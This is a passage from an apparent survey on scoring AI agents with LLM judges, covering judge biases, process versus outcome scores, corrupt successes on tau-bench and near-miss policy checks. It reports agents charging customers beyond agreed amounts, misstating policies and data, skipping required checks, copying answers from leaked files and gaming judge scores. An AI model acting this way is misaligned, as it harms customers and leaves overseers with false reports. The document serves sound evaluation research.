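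- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading an output or repeating a failed call unchanged.

The label of 0 stops the agent from losing marks for reasonable exploration. After an error, later steps get −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something that doesn't depend on it. For example, if an agent queries the wrong year and then computes an average from the result, both steps get −1, even if the arithmetic is right.

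Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps. They could see an official solution and labels from three language models. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the models' labels, its labels matched the original ones on 84.1 percent of steps. The models' labels may have made the experts agree slightly more often, or labelling may be harder without them.

The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the experts on 81.6 percent of steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8 percent of runs. The second figure is more relevant to a developer, who usually wants to know where a run went wrong. Judges did worst on neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. These steps are hard to judge because whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the results later.

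Judges generally used +1 too often, much as some judges in RuVerBench accepted partial evidence. An evaluator who can check only some verdicts should therefore start with the passes, unless the judge is strict.

### One impression colouring every score

Separate scores are useful only if the judge assesses each dimension independently. A judge may rate an agent's approach highly just because it rated the answer highly, much as teachers sometimes give higher marks to essays in neat handwriting. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

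In an example from Peng and colleagues, condensed from a real run, the judge seems to have applied the wrong criterion. The agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused, but explained that a rule forbade it. The judge was supposed to check whether the agent had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. It passed the agent for correctly refusing to reveal the key, even though the agent had mentioned the rule.

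*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant larger study, evaluated assistants that act without waiting for a request. LLM judges scored how much a user would trust the assistant in runs by 23 combinations of model and agent software. Oh and colleagues separately measured how capable the assistant was and how often it respected the user's wishes about acting without approval. Capability correlated only weakly with respecting those wishes (r = 0.34) but much more strongly with the judges' trust scores (r = 0.70). Claude Opus 5 scored 4.6 out of 5 for perceived technical competence, one component of trust, but matched users' preferences about approval only 52 percent of the time.

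People reacted differently. Thirty participants read scripted logs in which the assistant always did its work correctly but sometimes acted without permission. Despite the correct work, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them.

This suggests a halo effect but is not a controlled test of one, because the people and the judges rated different material, and it is reasonable for trust to depend partly on competence. To isolate the effect, an evaluator needs pairs of runs that differ in only one dimension. Runs A and B have identical answers, so their correctness scores should be identical. If a judge that sees both full records gives run B a lower correctness score, its assessment of the method has affected that score.

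### A known outcome colouring the process score

A judge that is told an answer is wrong may criticise faults in the method that it would overlook if the answer were right. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* found that judges changed their scores for an action when they saw what happened next.

*AgentProcessBench* shows how hard this problem can be to detect. Failed runs contain many more bad steps than successful ones, so a judge could do quite well without reading the steps. One such judge could label every step +1. Another could know only whether the run succeeded, and label every step +1 if it did and −1 if it didn't. Fan and colleagues' published averages let us estimate how often each would match the experts.

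| Source of the tasks | Every step +1 | Outcome only | Best real judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 53% | 73% | 77% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 38% | 66% | 80% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 77% | 59% | 82% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 66% | 66% | 83% |

On HotpotQA, the outcome-only judge would come within about 4 points of the best real judge. On GAIA, it would match GPT-5.2, which also scored 66 percent, so GPT-5.2's accuracy there doesn't show whether it considered the steps. The results on τ²-bench are more reassuring because the best judge was far ahead of both shortcuts. The experts saw official solutions, so their labels could contain the same bias, and a judge that shared it would look more accurate than it is.

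Evaluators should therefore report a judge's accuracy separately for failed and successful runs. They can also test the judge on runs A and C, which are identical until the last word of the answer. A fair judge gives both the same score for approach. If run C scores lower on approach when the judge can see the answers, and the difference disappears when the evaluator hides them, the outcome was affecting the score.

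### Hiding answers and separating calls

Akinpelu and colleagues use a separate prompt for each dimension in EnergyEvals, and they leave the expected answer out of the approach prompt. This removes the most direct clue to whether the agent's answer is correct. But the prompt includes the record of the agent's steps, which may end with the agent's answer, and a judge can sometimes recognise a wrong answer without a reference. For example, it might notice that $48.20 per kilowatt-hour is far too high a price for electricity. Deleting the final answer before scoring approach is easy and would hide run C's mistake completely, but it works less well when the error also appears in an earlier thought or a line of code.

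Scoring each dimension in a separate call should reduce the halo effect, because the judge has no other score to be consistent with. The best evidence for this is indirect. Jia and colleagues used one judge to assess which tools the agent chose and another to assess how it called them, and the two judges flagged almost unrelated sets of runs. This would be unlikely if a general impression had determined both scores.

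An evaluator could even make a separate call for each criterion. Peng and colleagues tested this on a fifth of RuVerBench with six judges. For research reports, putting several criteria in one call made little difference. For coding runs, every judge became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points.

Dücker and colleagues got a different result with Gandalf. They measured its F1 score for detecting unmet criteria.

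| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost of judging all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Cutting the batch size from 64 criteria to 16 helped slightly, and smaller batches only added cost. The results may differ because Gandalf can reopen a file for each criterion, while the judges in RuVerBench had to assess every criterion from one long text. Separate calls can be expensive when each one includes the whole run. Autorubric with GPT-5.4 cost $189 on a single banking task, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the test.

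Both experiments measured only accuracy, not the halo effect. One call per dimension is a sensible default, since the judge scores each dimension separately without the evaluator resending the run for every criterion. The price task would need three calls for its seven criteria. If a dimension has many criteria and the runs are long, the evaluator can split that dimension across several calls and check whether the verdicts change.

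### Shuffling, repeated votes and panels

*MCP-Bench* scores every dimension in one prompt. A judge's scores can depend on the order of the criteria, so Wang and colleagues run the judge five times, shuffling the dimensions and the criteria within them each time, and average the scores.

In one test, three people rated their agreement with each of the judge's scores as 0 (disagree), 1 (partly agree) or 2 (agree). Their average rating rose from 1.24 with a single unshuffled judgement to 1.43 with shuffling and averaging. On 50 other tasks, the scores from three judge models also became slightly more alike. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 16.8 to 15.1 percent. For comparison, scores of 5, 6 and 7 have a coefficient of 13.6 percent.

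The improvement is modest, and it could come entirely from averaging five judgements, because Wang and colleagues didn't test shuffling by itself. An average of 1.43 also leaves plenty of disagreement, even though people tend to be drawn towards a score they see before giving their own opinion. Shuffling can't remove the halo effect either, because a strong impression that raises every score will do so in any order.

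Repeating a judgement helps when the judge's verdict varies from one attempt to the next. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and that coding runs benefited more than reports. Further votes did little because the judge made the remaining errors every time.

A panel of different models can correct some of those errors. If three judges are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if they all make the same mistakes. Real panels should fall in between. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16 percent on reports and 21 percent on coding runs. If overlap means the errors two judges share divided by the errors either makes, two independent judges with 10 percent error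 rates would have an overlap of about 5 percent. The models' errors are therefore related, but most are not shared, so a mixed panel should beat repeated votes by one model.

Akinpelu and colleagues use such a panel for EnergyEvals, taking the median score from GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. They compared the judges' scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the 139 questions where it did at least as well as every other agent. All three judges gave the same score on 69 questions, two agreed on 51, and all three differed on 19. This is decent agreement, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did relatively well on these questions, and clearly correct answers are probably easier to score. The figures also cover only accuracy, and judges could easily disagree more about approach, which is harder to judge.

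Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, were also among the seven agents being tested. Because the judges' scores were combined by taking the median, neither could raise its own score without support from another judge. Their accuracy scores were the lowest of the seven, which shows no obvious favouritism, but an evaluator can avoid the risk by choosing judges that aren't being tested.

### Why judges agree on rankings but not on scores

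Two judges can rank agents identically and still disagree about how good they are. Suppose an agent meets a share p of the criteria. The judge accepts a share a of the criteria that the agent met, and wrongly accepts a share b of those it didn't meet. Then

measured score = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p.

A better agent gets a higher score as long as a is greater than b. The table compares a lenient judge (a = 0.98, b = 0.20) with a strict one (a = 0.85, b = 0.03).

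| True score | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.4% | 68.6% |
| 70% | 74.6% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 66.8% | 52.2% |

Both judges rank the agents in the same order, but the strict judge's scores are about 14 points lower. With a pass mark of 70 percent, the lenient judge would approve two of the agents and the strict judge none.

Judge errors also make agents look more alike. In the formula, the true gap between two agents is multiplied by a − b, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. At GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4 percent on coding runs, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.9. At the small Qwen model's 71.6 percent, it would appear as 4.3, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

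Small changes to the instructions can change a judge's strictness. When Dücker and colleagues gave the judge Gandalf written guidance about banking conventions, it marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught more real failures but also raised more false alarms, so its F1 barely changed. Every agent's score would fall even though the judge was no more accurate. The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different judges. In Peng and colleagues' test, an instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding runs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

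Rankings are reliable only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every agent. If it scores long, confident reports more leniently, it will pass more of both the good runs (rate a) and the bad runs (rate b) from agents that write them, which can change the ranking. An evaluator should therefore estimate both rates for each agent from human-scored runs, then estimate the true score as (measured score − b)/(a − b). Anyone who sets a minimum passing score needs this correction, or should at least choose the minimum using the same judge's scores on runs that people have already accepted or rejected.

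### Optimising agents against a judge

Judge scores can also improve agents, and the simplest way is to make several attempts and keep the one the judge selects. Fan and colleagues tried this with eight attempts at each question in a GAIA test set. A majority vote among the answers was right 49.1 percent of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.4 percent. As the judge, DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning reached 56.6 percent by picking the first attempt it rated successful, and 64.2 percent by using step scores to choose among all the attempts it rated successful.

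Adding step scores improved results with all five judges, which supports scoring the process as well as the outcome. But the test was small: the percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the improvement from 56.6 to 64.2 percent would amount to four questions.

For all five judges, choosing the run with the most +1 steps worked worse than choosing the one with the highest share of +1 steps. For three of them, it was also worse than ignoring the steps altogether. A longer run has more chances to collect +1 labels, so the count rewards length. Selection can only choose the longest of eight existing runs, but an agent trained on the count could learn to add harmless steps indefinitely.

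Training on judge scores also magnifies rare mistakes. For example, a judge might accept 95 percent of sound runs and 5 percent of unsound ones. A developer who trains the agent on the accepted runs would then also be training it on the unsound runs the judge missed.

| Sound runs before judging | Unsound runs among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% |

Almost every accepted run is a good example on easy tasks, but nearly a third are bad on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn. If the bad runs have something in common, training will reinforce it. For instance, if the judge sometimes accepts the sentence "I have checked the whole year" as true, the agent will write it more often. Its score will then rise even though its data are no more complete. This is over-optimisation, in which an agent's score keeps rising after the agent has stopped improving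 at the task.

Developers can train a more accurate judge, which should delay the problem. Fan and colleagues used 800 of their labelled runs to train a model to label steps, which raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3 to 74.6 percent. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary runs may not be accurate on runs by an agent that has been rewarded for the judge's mistakes. Dücker and colleagues didn't test whether Gandalf's better verdicts lead to better-trained agents.

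Developers should therefore also have a second judge from another provider and some humans score runs, and keep those scores out of training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the others stay flat, the agent is learning to raise that judge's scores without getting better at the task, and more training on the same scores will probably make the problem worse.

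## Correct answers reached by unsound methods

Runs A, B and D all pass the price task, but only run A's method would work reliably for another hub. This matters if people use an agent's scores to predict how well it will do on later tasks, if an unsound method can succeed on the test tasks and fail on others, and if outcome scoring gives a success the same mark whether or not the method was sound. Under those conditions, an outcome score can overstate how well an agent will do later, and nobody can tell from the score by how much.

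The first premise holds for nearly every benchmark, because hardly anyone needs the benchmark's own tasks done. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often unsound methods succeed, which researchers can measure.

### Luck, recall, flawed tests and broken rules

A correct result can hide a bad method in at least four ways.

| Cause of the success | Example | When the method would fail |
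|---|---|---|
| Luck | Run D averages twelve days of prices and lands within 5 percent | At a hub where those twelve days were unusual |
| Unaided recall | Run B gives the price from memory | For a year after the model's training data ends |
| A flaw in the test | The agent copies the price from an answer file that the evaluator left on the server | When there is no answer file |
| A broken rule | A support agent refunds a genuine customer without checking their identity | When the person asking is an impostor |

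Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,136 coding-agent runs that passed their tests and labelled 122 of them (10.7 percent) "Lucky Passes" because the process scored poorly. A program then sorted these by cause. In 42 runs, the agent made one poorly planned attempt after another until something worked. In 41, it fixed only part of the problem and passed because the tests were incomplete. Another 19 were short fixes that the agent never verified, 5 involved long, aimless exploration, and 15 were valid but unusual solutions.

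Excluding those 15, which don't belong in a count of unsound methods, leaves 107 runs, or 9.4 percent. Some of these shouldn't be called lucky either, because trying fixes until the tests pass is a method that works when the tests are thorough and each attempt takes little time or compute. The 41 partial fixes are the most worrying, because the user would get software that still has part of the bug. But the program identified them from signals such as low overlap with other passing runs, so some may be complete fixes that were just shorter.

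It is harder to detect when a model recalls an answer instead of working it out. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 pieces of written reasoning by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50 to 69 percent of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below the paper's cutoff for soundness. The average was 68 percent on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, and 55 percent on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. This difference is consistent with the models sometimes remembering a fact and explaining it poorly. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and these models are much weaker than current agents, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents reach correct answers by unsound methods.

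An evaluator can't tell from the number of tool calls whether an agent relied on memory. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, an agent run with four different models explored software projects, including well-known ones such as Flask and scikit-learn. In some runs, it was told to treat anything it already knew about the project as weak intuition and to rely on the code it read. With all four models, the numbers of turns, files opened and lines read stayed close to those in ordinary runs. Either the instruction had little effect, or it changed how the agent used what it read, which these counts don't measure. To rule out recall, an evaluator has to check whether the answer is grounded in what the agent read.

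Reading an agent's run can show whether it reached a correct answer by a sound method. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, agents with correct answers typically found the relevant record and extracted the specific fact before answering. The LLM judge that read these runs also called some of them "lucky".

The fourth cause is a broken rule. *Beyond Task Completion* calls a run a corrupt success if the agent reaches the right end state but violates a required procedure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term false success for the opposite case, in which the agent reports that it has finished but the end state is wrong.

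Outcome scoring catches false success and many broken rules. The tools in τ²-bench will carry out some forbidden requests, such as cancelling a non-refundable reservation, as long as the arguments are well formed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that in 78 percent of failures on airline tasks, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Comparing the database with the reference reveals these mistakes, but it misses cases where an agent breaks a rule and the database still ends up right.

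### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

*Beyond Task Completion* introduces Procedure-Aware Evaluation (PAE) to find such cases. PAE separates what an agent looks up, what it changes and what it tells the user, and checks whether these are consistent with each other and with the policy.

In the paper's example of the checks, a customer wants to move a flight to March 7. The agent's lookup shows that the flight is on March 5 and cost $200. Under the policy, changes are free within 24 hours and otherwise cost $50.

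| Check | What the judge compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | The agent's statements and the tool outputs | The agent says the flight cost $150 |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the policy and its actual text | The agent says all changes are free |
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | The agent changes the flight before the customer confirms |
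| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did and what it did | The agent charges $50 and reports that there was no fee |

Two more checks concern the customer. Intent adherence is whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and question fulfilment is whether it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't. Each of the six checks gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a violation, and each is a gate:

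gated success = success × data faithfulness × policy faithfulness × policy compliance × execution consistency × intent adherence × question fulfilment.

The judge also scored tone, privacy and whether the agent was dealing with the right account, but every agent had perfect scores on these, so using them as gates would have made no difference.

The researchers ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-4.1 played the customers. GPT-5, as the judge, was given the policy, the reference information for the task and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn where each violation occurred. The fourth column below is the share of successes with at least one violation, and pass^4 is the probability that all four attempts succeed.

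| Tasks and agent | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Shop, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Shop, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

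The gates also reverse the ranking of Mistral and Kimi on the shop tasks. Mistral has the higher success rate, 0.68 to 0.61, but the lower gated success rate, 0.16 to 0.27. A company that chose between them by outcome would pick Mistral, which breaks procedure in three-quarters of its successes.

GPT-5's problem on the shop tasks seems to be inconsistency more than inability. It succeeded cleanly in at least one of four attempts on 87 percent of tasks, but in all four on only 24 percent.

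The agents also tended to break different rules. The table counts the violations the judge flagged in successful airline runs. Some runs had more than one.

| Violation | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Policy faithfulness | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Data faithfulness | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Execution consistency | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Intent or unanswered question | 4 | 1 | 6 |

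GPT-5 rarely misreported data but sometimes took actions the policy didn't allow, such as offering unauthorised compensation. Kimi's errors were mostly misstatements of the policy, such as an invented 48-hour window for free cancellation. Mistral often got figures wrong, and in one run quoted a total of $282 when the tool outputs implied $542. These counts are small, particularly for GPT-5, so they are more useful as a guide to what a developer should look for than as stable profiles of the models.

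### An upgrade at three times the agreed price

One of Mistral's airline runs shows that a correct end state can hide a serious violation. The customer, Omar Rossi, wants to upgrade a ticket from basic economy to economy, put it in his own name and add three checked bags.

1. The agent looks up the reservation, which shows a payment of $161.
2. Without looking up economy fares, it tells him that the ticket cost $131, that the new price is an estimated $200 and that the upgrade will cost $69.
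3. He agrees to pay $69 from his gift card.
4. The agent makes the change. The economy fare turns out to be $340, and the system takes $209 from the gift card.
5. The agent reports the new total and the $209 charge but doesn't mention that he had agreed to $69. It then handles the bags and the name correctly.

The run gets full marks in τ-bench because the reference database also has an upgraded ticket paid for by gift card, and the task requires no particular text in the agent's messages. The database doesn't record what the customer agreed to, so comparing databases can't reveal the problem.

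The paper says the customer in this run left believing he had paid $69, but its own transcript shows the agent reporting the $209 charge. The paper also treats the $131 as invented, but it was probably the real fare, since $340 minus $131 is exactly the $209 that the system charged. The $161 payment may have covered something else as well. The agent's approach was still unsound, because it made up the $200 estimate and spent $209 with permission for only $69.

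### How many of the violations are real

Judge errors add up across the six gates. If each gate independently flags 5 percent of clean runs by mistake, a clean success passes all six with probability 0.95⁶ = 0.74, so the judge would flag about 26 percent of clean successes. The judge flagged 27 percent of GPT-5's successes, which, without more evidence, is compatible with an agent that never broke a rule.

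The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them, or 95 percent. The approximate totals below are calculated from the success rates, given 50 airline tasks with four attempts each.

| Agent | Successes | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 | 32 | 30 | 25% |
| Kimi | 96 | 36 | 34 | 35% |
| Mistral | 80 | 63 | 60 | 75% |

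On these figures, the judge wrongly flagged 7 of about 172 clean successes. That is a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, or about 0.7 percent per gate. If the manual review was right, false alarms explain little of the result on the airline tasks.

The review was less demanding than an independent one because the reviewers checked cases the judge had already labelled as violations, and a plausible written accusation is easy to agree with. They confirmed 89 percent of 150 alleged violations of various types. The share is probably higher for whole runs, since one real violation is enough to make a run corrupt. The reviewers didn't read all the flagged shop runs, so the 76 percent figure for Mistral there depends more on the judge's labels.

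A third check used a program to look for agent actions that weren't in the benchmark's reference. It found one in 155 of the 171 cases where the judge had flagged a forbidden action. This supports the judge's flags but doesn't prove them, since an agent can take an action that isn't in the reference without breaking any rule.

GPT-5 was also judging its own runs. If it was lenient with itself, more than 27 percent of its successes were corrupt. The reviewers couldn't have detected this because they only read runs that the judge had flagged. GPT-5's lead over the other agents is therefore less certain than it looks in the table. The reversal between Kimi and Mistral doesn't have this problem because GPT-5 was judging two other companies' models.

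The benchmark itself caused some of the violations. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket, which the policy doesn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change it or add insurance, then offered a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. The judge recorded that the agent had failed to do what it promised. Making the booking would have failed the run, because the reference database has no new reservation. The run still counts as a confirmed corrupt success, because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a human after she refused.

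The paper attributes that missing booking to the simulator. In two of its three detailed cases for Mistral, the customer also confirmed and ended the conversation in one message, but there the paper counts the missing action as the agent's failure. Both runs remain corrupt because they have other violations, including a made-up flight in one of them. However, the simulator caused some of Mistral's 14 execution violations, including four that the paper's appendix attributes to it.

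The gates also don't account for severity. Kimi said that basic economy tickets can't be modified, omitting an exception for cabin upgrades, and this disqualifies a run just as Mistral's $209 charge does. Other checks can be stricter and count violations a customer wouldn't notice. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude broke a rule against sending text and a tool call in the same message in 128 of 140 runs on τ²-bench. Agents also skipped a required calculator and correctly added $248 and $259 themselves. The range of 27 to 78 percent is best read as the share of successes with some procedural fault, not the share that would have harmed someone. *Beyond Task Completion* suggests weighting violations by risk in future, which would make the number more useful.

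### Counting skipped checks with code

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower method that doesn't rely on an LLM's opinion of each run. It searches for runs in which the agent changed a record without first looking up the information that the policy required. Suppose an airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says they booked this morning. If the agent cancels without checking the booking date and the customer was telling the truth, the database is correct and the run passes.

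A language model writes guard code from the policy in advance. For each call that changes a record, a program replays the guard code and notes which lookups the code needs. It then searches the agent's earlier calls for those lookups or others that return the same information. For example, the agent could get the booking date from a list of all the customer's reservations or from the details of one. If the program finds no such lookups, the call is a near miss.

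Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks. Depending on the model, 8 to 17 percent of successful runs that changed a record contained a near miss. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the best version of the search code matched all of these labels.

This is good evidence that corrupt success is real and not an artifact of a harsh LLM judge or faults in the original benchmark. The rates are lower than PAE's, but they cover only missing lookups, not false statements to the customer or changes made without consent. The models were also different.

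*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts calls instead of runs. In a plain *ReAct* agent's successful runs, 25.4 percent of the calls that changed airline records and 47.6 percent of those that changed retail records lacked a required lookup. A system that guided the agent through the workflow reduced these figures to 15.6 and 34.7 percent. The problem is therefore common in retail tasks as well, but these percentages don't show that it has grown since *Near-Miss*, because the denominators differ.

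### Whether more testing would be enough

A critic could accept these findings and still see no need for process scores. If an evaluator uses enough varied tasks and repeats each one, unsound methods should eventually produce wrong results and lower the outcome score.

With enough tasks, an evaluator can predict from outcome scores alone how often a method that succeeds by luck will fail. Suppose run D's method gives an answer within 5 percent of the correct value at 30 percent of hubs. An agent that uses it at 100 hubs will score about 30 percent, which is a fair estimate of its chance of success at the next hub. The evaluator can also use outcome scores to detect answers recalled from training, by asking about data newer than the model. A process score still helps to explain the failures.

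Varying the tasks helps less when the tests are flawed, because a whole set of tasks can share the same flaw. In *τ-bench*, an agent that returned only empty responses passed every airline task whose correct outcome was an unchanged database, no matter how much the customers' stories differed.

Requiring repeated success does little by itself to screen out rule violations. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 percent of the shop tasks, but did so without any violation on only 24 percent. The judge therefore found at least one violation in 59 percent of the tasks that GPT-5 completed every time. False alarms can't account for this if the judge was as accurate as on the airline tasks. At 4 percent per run, they would affect only 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15 percent of tasks with four clean successes.

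The critic's best response is to write tasks in which breaking the rule changes the result. Suppose a customer claims to have booked this morning but actually booked last week. An agent that skips the date check will wrongly cancel the booking, and the error will be visible in the database. Evaluators should include such tasks because they show that the rule matters and can be scored without a judge.

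They are an inefficient way to find rare violations. Suppose an agent skips the date check in 10 percent of cancellations, and one task has a dishonest customer. In four attempts at that task, the chance of seeing at least one wrongful cancellation is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If 24 other tasks involve cancellations by honest customers, with four attempts each, the records of those 96 runs will contain about ten skipped checks, all of which outcome scoring would ignore.

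An evaluator would also have to anticipate every situation in which a rule matters. *PROBE* (2026) argues that fixed sets of tasks miss violations because some arise only with a rare database state, an ambiguous request or a particular tool output. To vary the tests, it trains a model to steer conversations towards violations. It then uses process scoring to detect them, checking the full record against the policy.

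Some violations would not change the database in any task. In one of Kimi's runs, the agent told a customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm. In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as "regular", but still described her as a Gold member in its summary for the human who took over. The database was correct in both runs. The critic could redefine the outcome to include everything the agent says, but checking those statements against the tool outputs requires reading the run, which is process scoring.

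An evaluator could find many broken rules without an LLM judge, because a program can search for missing calls. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests whether agents comply with written procedures, sorted 10,895 failed checks by cause. In 76 percent of them, the agent had never made a required call. Errors in the order of calls were much less common.

### Trading agents and noisy outcomes

The argument that more testing exposes luck also depends on more testing being practical. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where it often isn't. They gave agents simulated money to trade six cryptocurrencies and seventeen US stocks at live prices from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Every four hours, each agent gathered information and decided whether to trade. Its holdings carried over, so a good or bad purchase affected its later results.

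The researchers tested five models in several set-ups. One gave the agent a large collection of tools, and others added a memory, a set of trading rules or a team of specialised agents. Each set-up had a score for how well the agent used what it had been given. For example, an LLM judge's ratings of relevance, efficiency, coverage and use of evidence made up 55 percent of the tool score. The rest came from programs that measured whether the agent found relevant tools, made valid calls and avoided inventing tools.

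The researchers ranked the models by return so far and by process score so far at 29 to 31 points in time during the month. They then counted how often two models swapped places.

| Set-up | Swaps in the return ranking | Swaps in the process ranking | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 21 | 0 | 180 |
| Memory | 19 | 5 | 280 |
| Trading rules | 19 | 8 | 300 |
| Team of agents | 29 | 2 | 180 |

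The agents' ranking by return often changed within a few days. Their ranking by process score was much steadier, but that counts only modestly in its favor. A process score averages over more decisions as the month goes on, so it fluctuates less, and a score that measured something useless could be just as steady.

Grok-4.20 had the highest return with the large tool collection, 7.79 percent, and the lowest tool score of the four models with usable results. Four models are too few to show that tool use and profit are unrelated or opposed. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.8, but ranking four models at random would produce a correlation at least that negative a sixth of the time. Each model also had only one account in each set-up, so nobody knows how Grok would have done in another month.

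A longer test would help, but slowly. Suppose the better of two traders gains an average of 0.05 percentage points a day on the other, and the daily gap has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the days are independent, the expected lead after n days is 0.05n points, with a standard deviation of √n points. The expected lead doesn't reach two standard deviations until day 1,600, more than four years later, when both models would be long obsolete. The evaluator can't get an independent result by rerunning the same month either, since the news and prices would be the same.

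Process scores give some information sooner. When Zhao and colleagues replaced single agents with teams, GPT-5.4's return rose by 2.45 percentage points. In those runs, the manager relied almost entirely on one specialist, and its score for involving different roles was 0.012 out of 1. A wide range of advice therefore probably didn't cause the increase.

The clearest example comes from the set-up with trading rules, where a program checked each decision against hard limits, including a 15 percent cap on any single asset. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return (5.77 and 5.74 percent), but DeepSeek obeyed every hard limit in 88 percent of its decision rounds and GPT-5.4 in 68 percent. GPT-5.4 often misjudged how large a holding would be after a purchase. Concentrating money in one asset can be profitable while its price rises, but a client who had set the 15 percent limit would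 want to know about the breaches before the price fell.

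## What separate scores show about differences between models

A dimension helps to tell models apart if the gaps between the models' scores are larger than the error in those scores and the scores provide information that the other dimensions don't. If every model gets the format right in 99 percent of its tool calls, that rate fails the first condition. A tool-usage score fails the second if it always ranks models in the same order as correctness.

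### Testing the two conditions

Evaluators often publish a score with a margin of error, such as 0.62 ± 0.07. Suppose two models have scores s₁ and s₂, with 95 percent margins m₁ and m₂. If the errors are independent, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce when

|s₁ − s₂| > √(m₁² + m₂²).

For scores of 0.62 ± 0.07 and 0.56 ± 0.05, the gap would have to exceed 0.086 to pass this test, so a gap of 0.06 could easily be noise. The test is less strict than requiring that the two intervals don't overlap. If both margins are 0.05, a gap of 0.071 is enough, although the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 0.10.

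Margins of error like these usually account only for the choice of tasks, not for the judge's errors, which can be larger on one dimension than on another. When Zhao and colleagues had two judges score tool use in the same 680 runs, the judges agreed more on some dimensions than on others.

Spearman's rank correlation is a simple check of the second condition. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two dimensions,

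ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation between two dimensions is 1 if they rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

### Twenty models on MCP-Bench

Wang and colleagues published scores for 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. The scores date from 2025 and are no longer a good basis for choosing a model, because newer models have replaced all 20. They are still useful for studying the dimensions, because few evaluations score so many models in so many ways. The paper reports no rank correlations, but readers can calculate them from its tables.

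| Measure | Scored by | Lowest | Highest | Rank correlation with task fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema compliance | Program | 85.0% | 99.9% | 0.92 |
| Execution success | Program | 86.2% | 99.1% | 0.82 |
| Task fulfilment | LLM judge | 0.26 | 0.68 | |
| Grounding | LLM judge | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Tool appropriateness | LLM judge | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Dependency awareness | LLM judge | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
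| Tool calls per task | Program | 16 | 156 | −0.34 |

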